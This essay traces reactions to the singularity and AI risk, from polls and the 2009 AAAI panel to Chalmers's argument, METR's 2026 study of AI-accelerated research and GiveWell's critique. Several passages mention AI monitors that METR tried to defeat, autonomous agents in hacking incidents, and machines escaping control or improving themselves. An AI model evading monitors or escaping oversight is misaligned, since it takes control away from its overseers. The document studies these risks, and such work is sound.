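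The researchers also checked whether the fear of losing control had grown outside the *Times*. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a hand-checked sample of 100 posts, about four in five of the program's positive results were correct. The share of posts expressing the fear rose much as it had in the newspaper. This is some evidence of a wider change, but people on Reddit often discuss articles they have just read, so the posts may partly reflect press coverage.

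### What the count could miss

The researchers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. A few articles could noticeably change the figure for any one year, so the long-term rise is more reliable than any single peak.

The labels also contain errors, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the same share of loss-of-control labels were wrong under the one-vote rule, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. These mistakes would make the fear look more common than it was, but they would produce a rise only if workers made more of them with recent articles. That is possible, since the workers rated the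 articles after Hawking's and Musk's warnings and may have read the same fear into ambiguous paragraphs.

A more serious problem for studying the singularity is that Fast and Horvitz collected only paragraphs containing one of their three search terms. Vance's 2010 article on Singularity University appeared in the *Times* itself, but the workers would have seen a paragraph about living for 700 years only if it also mentioned AI or a robot. The study probably missed more of the hopeful version of the singularity than of the frightening one, because the hopeful version was often about medicine and bodies, while the frightening one was nearly always about machines.

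Counting the word "singularity" in books or web searches would avoid this problem but cause others. Physicists and mathematicians use the word for something else, and some journalists wrote about Kurzweil's forecasts without using it.

### What Americans expected by 2050

In April 2010 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, telephoned 1,546 American adults and asked what would happen in the next forty years. *Life in 2050* (Pew Research Center, 2010) reports that 81 per cent of the 779 people asked about computers expected them to be able to "carry on a conversation just like a human being", including 28 per cent who thought this would definitely happen. Pew asked the same people whether Jesus Christ would return to earth by 2050, and 41 per cent expected he would.

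Since 81 and 41 add up to 122, at least 22 per cent of them must have expected both, so for these people faith in machines had not replaced religious faith. The poll also suggests that one part of Kurzweil's forecast was already mainstream opinion before *Time* put him on its cover, although the public allowed computers two more decades than he did. But a computer that talks like a person need not be smarter than one, and Pew didn't ask whether machines would improve themselves or escape control.

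The public was much more cautious about long life. Asked to choose, 42 per cent thought that many more people would live to 100 by 2050, and 50 per cent thought the number would be about the same as in 2010. In *Problems with Americans' Expectations of Life in 2050*, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2010) complained that the poll showed people expected too little of technology. Only 42 per cent thought scientists would be able to read thoughts from brain scans, which he believed computers could already do. Pew more accurately described this as something researchers were still exploring.

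Pew Research Center returned to the subject in spring 2013, two years after the *Time* cover. Its survey for *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 adults about medical treatments that would slow ageing enough for an ordinary person to reach 120 or more. Of these adults, 54 per cent had heard nothing about this possibility, and only 7 per cent had heard a lot. A quarter expected this to happen by 2050.

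Fifty-six per cent of respondents said they would refuse the treatment and 38 per cent would take it, yet 68 per cent thought most other people would take it. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and only 9 per cent wanted to live past 100. Two-thirds thought only the wealthy would get the treatment.

The 2013 poll is the best evidence from the period on how far the promise of immortality had spread, and it suggests not very far. It also offers little support for the theory that people want radical life extension as a substitute for religion. If that were common, people without a religion should have been keener than others, but 43 per cent of them thought life extension would be good for society, compared with 41 per cent of the whole sample. Belief in God and attendance at services were only weakly related to people's answers, if at all. However, the poll asked about living to 120, which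 is far short of immortality, and because Pew deliberately left the method vague, the results show little about uploading.

A third poll, in February 2014, also found more optimism about technology in general than enthusiasm for particular inventions. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) reports that 59 per cent of 1,001 adults expected technology to make people's lives mostly better, while 30 per cent expected mostly worse. About half thought that computers would create art as well as people do within fifty years. But 72 per cent would refuse a brain implant to improve their memory or mental capacity. Such an implant would be a modest first step towards the merger with machines that Kurzweil looked forward to. Even among college graduates, only 37 per cent would accept one.

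Pew also asked people to name one futuristic invention they would like to own. Pew Research Center's *Survey Questions* (2014) reports that 1 per cent, or about ten people, chose the ability to live forever. A time machine was the choice of 9 per cent, and another 9 per cent wanted better health, a longer life or a cure for disease. Immortality, the singularity's most famous promise, was not on many people's minds, though the word "own" may have made them think of things like flying cars instead.

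### The first polls on AI as a threat

Polls on whether AI might destroy humanity followed soon after the warnings of 2014. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) appeared in the same month as Hawking's remark to the BBC. The Monmouth University Poll asked a similar question by telephone in spring 2015. In February 2016, CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked the public a series of half-joking questions. A British survey sponsored by the British Science Association came out the next month. YouGov carried it out, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) complained that the association had not linked to the full results.

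| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014 | Americans | Would full AI lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking had warned it could? | 27% probably would, 50% probably would not |
| Monmouth University Poll, March–April 2015 | 1,005 Americans | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
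| CBS News, February 2016 | 1,021 Americans | Is human or artificial intelligence the greater threat to humanity? | 30% artificial |
| British Science Association in Robohub, March 2016 | British public | Does AI threaten the long-term survival of humanity? | 36% yes |

The figures differ partly because the polls used different questions. People can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely, so Monmouth's figure should be higher than YouGov's. The polls also show opposite age patterns. In YouGov's, 38 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to end humanity, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65. In Monmouth's, 42 per cent of people under 35 were worried, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Neither poll is a safe basis for saying which generation was more afraid.

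Monmouth also asked how much people had heard about recent developments in AI, and only 12 per cent said a lot. Of these, 44 per cent were worried about human survival, compared with 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. That difference means little because only about 120 people said they had heard a lot, but there is no sign that following the news made people more afraid. Worry varied much more with education, at 54 per cent among people who had not gone beyond high school and 28 per cent among college graduates.

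The public was much more pessimistic about AI than the coverage in the *New York Times*. In the Monmouth poll, 42 per cent thought that AI would do more harm than good, 11 per cent thought the opposite, and 43 per cent expected equal amounts of each. The poll does not support Fast and Horvitz's finding of more optimism than pessimism, although they wrote that opinion polls did. When another firm asked the same question in 1987, 39 per cent expected more harm and 20 per cent more good. Many Americans therefore distrusted AI long before Kurzweil predicted a date for the singularity or Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

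The CBS poll is the hardest to interpret because some respondents were presumably joking, and the results don't show how many. It found that 68 per cent wanted an "off button" on all devices with AI, while 15 per cent thought it would be pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. When asked where they would take refuge from a robot army, 14 per cent chose to stay and welcome their new robot overlords.

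### Comparisons with 2025 and 2026

Monmouth repeated its question word for word in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that 55 per cent of 805 adults were worried about AI's threat to human survival, up from 44 per cent, a larger rise than sampling error can easily explain. The share who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, to 35 per cent, but opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good hardly changed.

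Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cannot simply be added to this trend, because it asked a different question. It found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, but the word "potentially" makes it easy to agree. A poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* the following month, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both results can be right, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent has good reason to be concerned but may not call the risk high. The share who were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent, is much closer to the ABC result.

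Questions about how people feel about AI are even harder to compare. In March 2025, 47 per cent of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said they felt concerned about advances in AI, but they could choose several feelings, and the question did not mention extinction.

Some recent polls ask about superintelligence directly. In September 2026 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette described it to 1,000 registered voters as AI that outdoes people in almost every field, such as science, strategy and persuasion, a description close to Bostrom's definition. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Pew, Monmouth and the other pollsters of 2010 to 2016 asked nothing equivalent, so no one can say how much opposition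 has grown.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes interviews that the same firm had conducted with 2,000 adults a year earlier. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of them did not support developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its questions need careful reading. Agreeing to wait for proof of safety is also easier than supporting a ban.

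The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This is not directly comparable with the 68 per cent who wanted an off button in the CBS poll, because CBS asked all adults about every device with AI and offered them a joke as an alternative.

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 per cent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Their main concern is human misuse of AI rather than a machine takeover. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of concern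 among 2,051 adults, and very few of them wanted to stop AI completely.

In the ABC poll, nearly twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs (65 per cent) as saw a high risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. But his biggest concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

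## How AI researchers and philosophers responded

AI researchers noticed the public's interest in the singularity several years before pollsters asked about AI as a threat. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. He told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that his profession would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". Philosophers took up the subject soon afterwards. Both groups encountered Good's argument, Kurzweil's forecasts and film plots mixed together, and the philosophers separated them more carefully.

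### The AAAI panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included the cognitive science pioneer Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind a prize-winning driverless car. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and mentioned Good and Vinge by name. David McAllester's subgroup looked at control and the pace of progress, Milind Tambe's at disruptive advances, and David Waltz's at ethics and law.

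After months of emails and phone calls, nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman chose it partly for its symbolism, because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published in August 2009, summarised the panel's views. The report placed Kurzweil's singularity at one end of a range of popular expectations and stories about runaway robots at the other, and called both "radical". The panel was sceptical of both, as well as of an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Its members suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention back to nearer problems. But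 they also agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely the different kinds were.

The panel proposed to reassure people about an intelligence explosion before anyone had done the research that some of its members said was needed. Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists should share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but they did not set those reasons out. It is reasonable to study an event considered unlikely, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but astronomers can reassure people because they have tracked most of the large asteroids.

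The panel's best argument was its description of slow progress. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, which was fair in early 2009. Researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s. The panel's members had spent their careers on problems that turned out to be much harder than anyone expected, so they understood the difficulty better than people who had only seen Kurzweil's graphs. Horvitz and Selman also pointed out that biologists in 1975 had faced an urgent problem because a new technique had suddenly made it possible to alter genes, and that AI had no equivalent.

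Good's argument was about what would happen after a very intelligent machine arrived, whereas slow progress is mainly evidence about when one will arrive. Someone who accepted everything Horvitz and Selman wrote about the pace of AI could still expect an intelligence explosion in 2060. To answer Good, the panel needed to deny either that people could ever build a machine better than themselves at designing machines, or that such a machine would build better ones. Horvitz and Selman described the idea accurately and said that the panel had reviewed earlier writing about it, but they never identified which step the panel's members rejected.

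Some panelists thought that non-experts felt a sense of urgency, and the example given was "a book and a forthcoming movie", both called *The Singularity Is Near*. Horvitz and Selman also wrote that novels and films fuelled the fear of intelligent machines. That may well explain why people were afraid, but it doesn't show whether their fear was justified. Judging by the interim report, the panel was mostly responding to Kurzweil and Hollywood films.

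At least one prominent member, McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control, disagreed with the general scepticism. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with him in the blog post *The Singularity*. McAllester was sure that computers would eventually out-think people and thought it could happen within a couple of decades. The first milestone he expected was easy conversation with computers, which people would notice when automated help systems actually helped. The second was an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. Fortnow thought this would never happen, because he believed people are more than computers. One of his readers compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

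The panel was much better at predicting nearer-term dangers. Its members foresaw malicious software that would learn about its victims and act in secret, and machines that would seem to care about people without feeling anything. According to the *Times*, they also worried that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. All of these problems have since become familiar. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* referred to several high-profile hacking incidents that year involving autonomous AI agents.

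### Alarm in the New York Times

The panel hoped to calm the public, but the *Times* ran the story on its front page under a headline about worried scientists. The second paragraph described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed", and the caption below a picture of a robot that could recharge itself read "Servant now, master later?" The article mentioned only further down that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

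The *Times* also reported that the meeting had changed Tom Mitchell's thinking. He had gone in believing that Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He said the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data collected about people's private lives, but he did not say it had convinced him of the predictions.

Horvitz, the panel's chairman, said technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture. Strudelkugel called this "the money quote" in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, the post that brought the story to Slashdot. The remark made Horvitz sound more dismissive than his report, which had at least asked for more research.

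### Selman's explanation

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk given about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

A warning from an outsider deserves less weight if it depends on knowing how well current systems work. Good's argument depends on that knowledge only for estimating when its prediction would come true. Good was also hardly an outsider to computing, having worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. The panelists seem to have judged the argument partly by the people repeating it most loudly.

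By the time of the talk, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptions. Even Stanley, Thrun's driverless car of 2005, drove "blind" in Selman's view. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to everything else they had built. Selman also mentioned large sets of human-labelled data and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

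The advance in perception came from neural nets. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for the view that hardware had been holding AI back, and admitted that researchers had not predicted it. Many had given up on neural nets. Kurzweil's critics had often accused him of paying too much attention to hardware, but he had been closer to the truth about its importance than much of the profession.

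Researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress, and none of Selman's reasons was a new argument about what a superintelligence would do. The change was sensible, since their earlier confidence had rested mainly on how fast they expected progress to be. But if five years of engineering could overturn that confidence, the panel should have been less ready to pass it on to the public.

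Selman still saw no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred safeguards, including mathematical proofs that a system would stay within limits and separate AI programs that monitor a system as it runs. AI companies now use AI monitors like these, and the independent evaluator METR has tested those at OpenAI and Anthropic by trying to defeat them.

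In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) question how far technical expertise can settle such disputes. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about philosophy and history: whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating. This describes the disagreement between Fortnow and McAllester well, since the two computer scientists differed over whether a mind is a machine. It fits Selman less well, because he changed his mind when computers began to get usable input from cameras and microphones.

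### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, and the following year he published it as a long paper that ends with a discussion of mind uploading. He complained that academics had largely ignored the singularity, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. He wanted to state the argument clearly enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

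He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than anybody, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there would be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long, "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

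He gave two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so AI made with either should soon lead to AI+.

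The third premise is Good's argument, and Chalmers identified the assumption it depends on. He called this the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original human designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those designers.

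Chalmers cited a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff for the idea that faster hardware could greatly speed up the process. If computer designers double the speed of hardware with every two years of work, and the designers are themselves programs running on that hardware, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling before speed became infinite, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human brains were anywhere near those limits.

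Chalmers showed that the argument for a singularity does not depend on intelligence being a single, measurable thing, which some psychologists deny it is. The argument requires only one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming skill, and other abilities that improve along with it. He thought scientific ability might well be one of these others, but was less sure about the ability to be happy.

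### Twenty-six replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. By his rough count, a singularity was judged likely in four of the articles, treated sympathetically as a possibility in about eleven more, viewed with mild scepticism in three and rejected outright in seven. Eight of the contributors were AI researchers, and only two of them, Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, rejected it outright. This balance is very different from the AAAI panel's, but the contributors were not a representative sample of the profession. Kurzweil was one of the eight, and people who dismiss a subject seldom write articles about it.

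McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defined each new machine as more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements could not shrink in that way. This is correct, but a critic can still doubt that machines would keep meeting the definition. Chalmers accepted that the proportionality thesis was open to question and that his case might depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles had focused on it.

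Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve such problems. If human minds are ordinary computers, then so are the minds of mice and of Einstein, and the difference between them is already enormous. An anonymous commenter on Fortnow's blog had tried a similar proof in 2009, arguing that a machine that can build another can also simulate it, so the second can do nothing that the first could not. The commenter then noticed that this proof ignores speed, since a person could in principle count to many billions but would die long before finishing.

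Aleksander thought that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a better one. Chalmers replied that machine learning might take a route quite unlike human intelligence and need no such knowledge. The language models of the 2020s have shown he was right, at least about how far engineers could get without that knowledge.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield offered "reality checks" from her field and worried that AI would process information without understanding it. Chalmers said the argument would be the same if "understanding" replaced "intelligence" throughout. Prinz (2013) saw a more serious problem in the possibility that human life might end long before a singularity. Chalmers could accept this because he had already counted disasters as exceptions.

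The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that people should worry about their dependence on the internet instead of the singularity, and McDermott said they should worry about environmental collapse followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. His reply also applies to the AAAI panel's wish to turn attention to nearer-term problems.

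Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom criticized Chalmers's argument from evolution. They pointed out that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so our existence would look the same to us whether evolution produced intelligence easily or only by extraordinary luck. Chalmers agreed that this weakened his argument and decided to rely mainly on brain emulation.

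The best test of Good's reasoning came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that pupils' brains have limits, so better teaching would bring smaller and smaller gains. The example shows that the form of Good's argument proves nothing by itself, though it does not refute him. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which people can find out only by studying the particular activity.

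### Essays with rebuttals, and a survey

Eden and his colleagues organised conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Eden says no participant argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, and he and his colleagues concluded that a proper debate had not yet taken place. To arrange one, they invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject to contribute to the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and printed a short rebuttal by a known critic after each essay. The book had separate parts for the intelligence explosion, the risks of AI, human enhancement and the views of critics. The critics' part included the essay that accused believers of blind faith.

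Eden considers the physicist Eric Chaisson's counterargument powerful. Chaisson measured the complexity of galaxies, animals and machines by how much energy flows through each gram of them, and found that the growth of complexity has long been accelerating. He accepted that something more intelligent than people may come next, but saw no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones. That may be true on the scale of the cosmos, but human extinction would not matter much on that scale either, so the argument offers people little comfort.

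Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040–2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Most expected superintelligence within thirty years after that. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

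Two of the groups surveyed were people at conferences on the theory or building of human-level AI, who probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did. But among the most cited authors, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was still 2050. This group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for all respondents. Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied, so their answers are weak evidence about the rest. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was 2047, and between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

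### Whether ridicule shut down the debate

Eden complained that critics treated the debate as illegitimate. Besides the jokes about nerds and the Rapture, he mentioned an American think tank that had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He thought such attacks gave the false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject was important.

The publication record counts against the strong claim that the subject was illegitimate. Bostrom had debated superintelligence with five commentators in the journal *Futures* years earlier, and in his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he reported that one critic agreed that the subject deserved serious attention. By the end of 2013, the main professional association in AI had appointed a panel on it, Eden had edited a book, and Chalmers, a leading philosopher, had published a paper on it and answered 26 commentators.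 Chalmers's paper has since received 427 citations.

However, publications can't show who stayed out of the debate. Some of Chalmers's supporters hoped his paper would allow junior academics to admit an interest they had kept quiet about, which suggests that those academics feared for their reputations. Chalmers also found that four of the seven firm sceptics who answered him expressed their doubts without really engaging with his premises.

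Eden's claim fits AI researchers better than philosophers, though "ridicule" is too strong a word for how most of the researchers responded. The AAAI panel was polite, but it grouped a serious argument with a bestseller and some films, expressed general doubt about all of them, and recommended reassuring people. A reader of its interim report could easily have concluded that there was nothing left to discuss.

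Eden also overstated how far the experts agreed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median dates for a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence were decades apart, and Chalmers's commentators ranged from certain to contemptuous. Experts really did disagree about the subject's importance, even where the mockery was unfair.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The AAAI panel doubted that computers would design computers more intelligent than themselves. By 2026, computers were doing part of that work. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.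 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

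A doubling would lead to an explosion only if each improvement in AI sped up the next by enough to keep the process going. This condition is Chalmers's proportionality thesis applied to programming and research. METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. In July 2026 METR had also published notes by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. Some members of the AAAI panel had asked for this sort of work in 2009.

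METR's estimate may be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

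In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi was surprised only that so many people were surprised. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Well-informed people had again underestimated the pace of AI, as Selman said his colleagues had before 2014.

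These findings make the panel's advice to reassure the public look premature, though they do not prove that the panel was wrong to doubt a full intelligence explosion, which has not happened. McAllester's forecast has held up much better than the panel's general view. People now talk easily with computers, and each generation of models helps to build the next, although no chain reaction runs without human help.

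Horvitz and Selman had also written that AI was in "stark contrast" to the genetics of 1975, when biologists halted some of their own experiments. In September 2026, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

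## Effects on the organisations working on AI risk

In 2011 the Singularity Institute told Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, that it cost about $500,000 a year to run. An organisation that small could gain a great deal from one enthusiastic millionaire, and lose as much if an influential scientist did not take it seriously. Some of its staff suspected that the word "singularity" drove away people they badly wanted to reach, although it had also brought them recruits, money and a well-known conference. By 2015 the most prominent people working on AI risk were using other terms, and at least one critic thinks they did so to distance themselves from their past.

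### A name that put people off

In 2012 someone at the institute posted *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* on LessWrong. According to the post, a potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, though the summary didn't mention accelerating change. The poster also had a friend in Britain who never used the word "Singularity" when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

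A commenter reported from direct experience that "a prestigious academic type" had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought that explaining the different meanings of "singularity" could make things worse, since an outsider might hear only a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves.

All these anecdotes come from people who worked for the institute or sympathised with it, and a group that fails to persuade scientists has an obvious motive to blame its name. Nobody in the discussion had heard the AI researcher's side. One sceptical reader asked whether the researcher would have thought any better of the institute after a longer look, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. The anecdotes are decent evidence that the confusion happened, but weak evidence of how common it was or whether it changed anyone's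 final opinion.

It was hard to find a name without awkward associations. "Center for AI Safety" was popular, but one reader warned that words like "safety" and "friendliness" would make people think of Hollywood. Another thought that "machine" was too reminiscent of robots, and a third that "Friendly" might suggest making androids to be friends with people. Someone proposed Cyberdyne Systems, the company behind Skynet in the *Terminator* films. (A different organisation now uses the name Center for AI Safety.)

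### Why GiveWell said no

Karnofsky's writing is much better evidence of whether the framings put off donors, because he recorded his reasons over several years. He helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and wrote the critique of the institute that LessWrong readers rated so highly in 2012.

As early as June 2010, he wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He still did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

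Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this reasoning "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you cannot quite rule out. Nick Beckstead, a commenter on the post, replied that a vote in a swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's Mugging. If a lifetime of donations had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about seven lives on average, counting only people already alive.

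Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not bother him if he trusted the figure. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, and he did not think he should invest in a story with no serious empirical grounding. The institute agreed with him about the mugging. Its representatives told him in 2011 that other people made the argument on their behalf, but that they did not make it themselves.

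One of Karnofsky's three main objections in his May 2012 critique was that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had tried to make it Friendly. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that its goals were safe, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers still made mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

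Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent carries out the action itself. A superintelligent tool could explain its recommendations and leave the decision to people. He argued that the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by concentrating on agents. Yudkowsky had written earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument vague.

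His last main objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to machines vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that narrower programs might change the world so much beforehand that any theory of Friendliness would be obsolete. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before computers existed.

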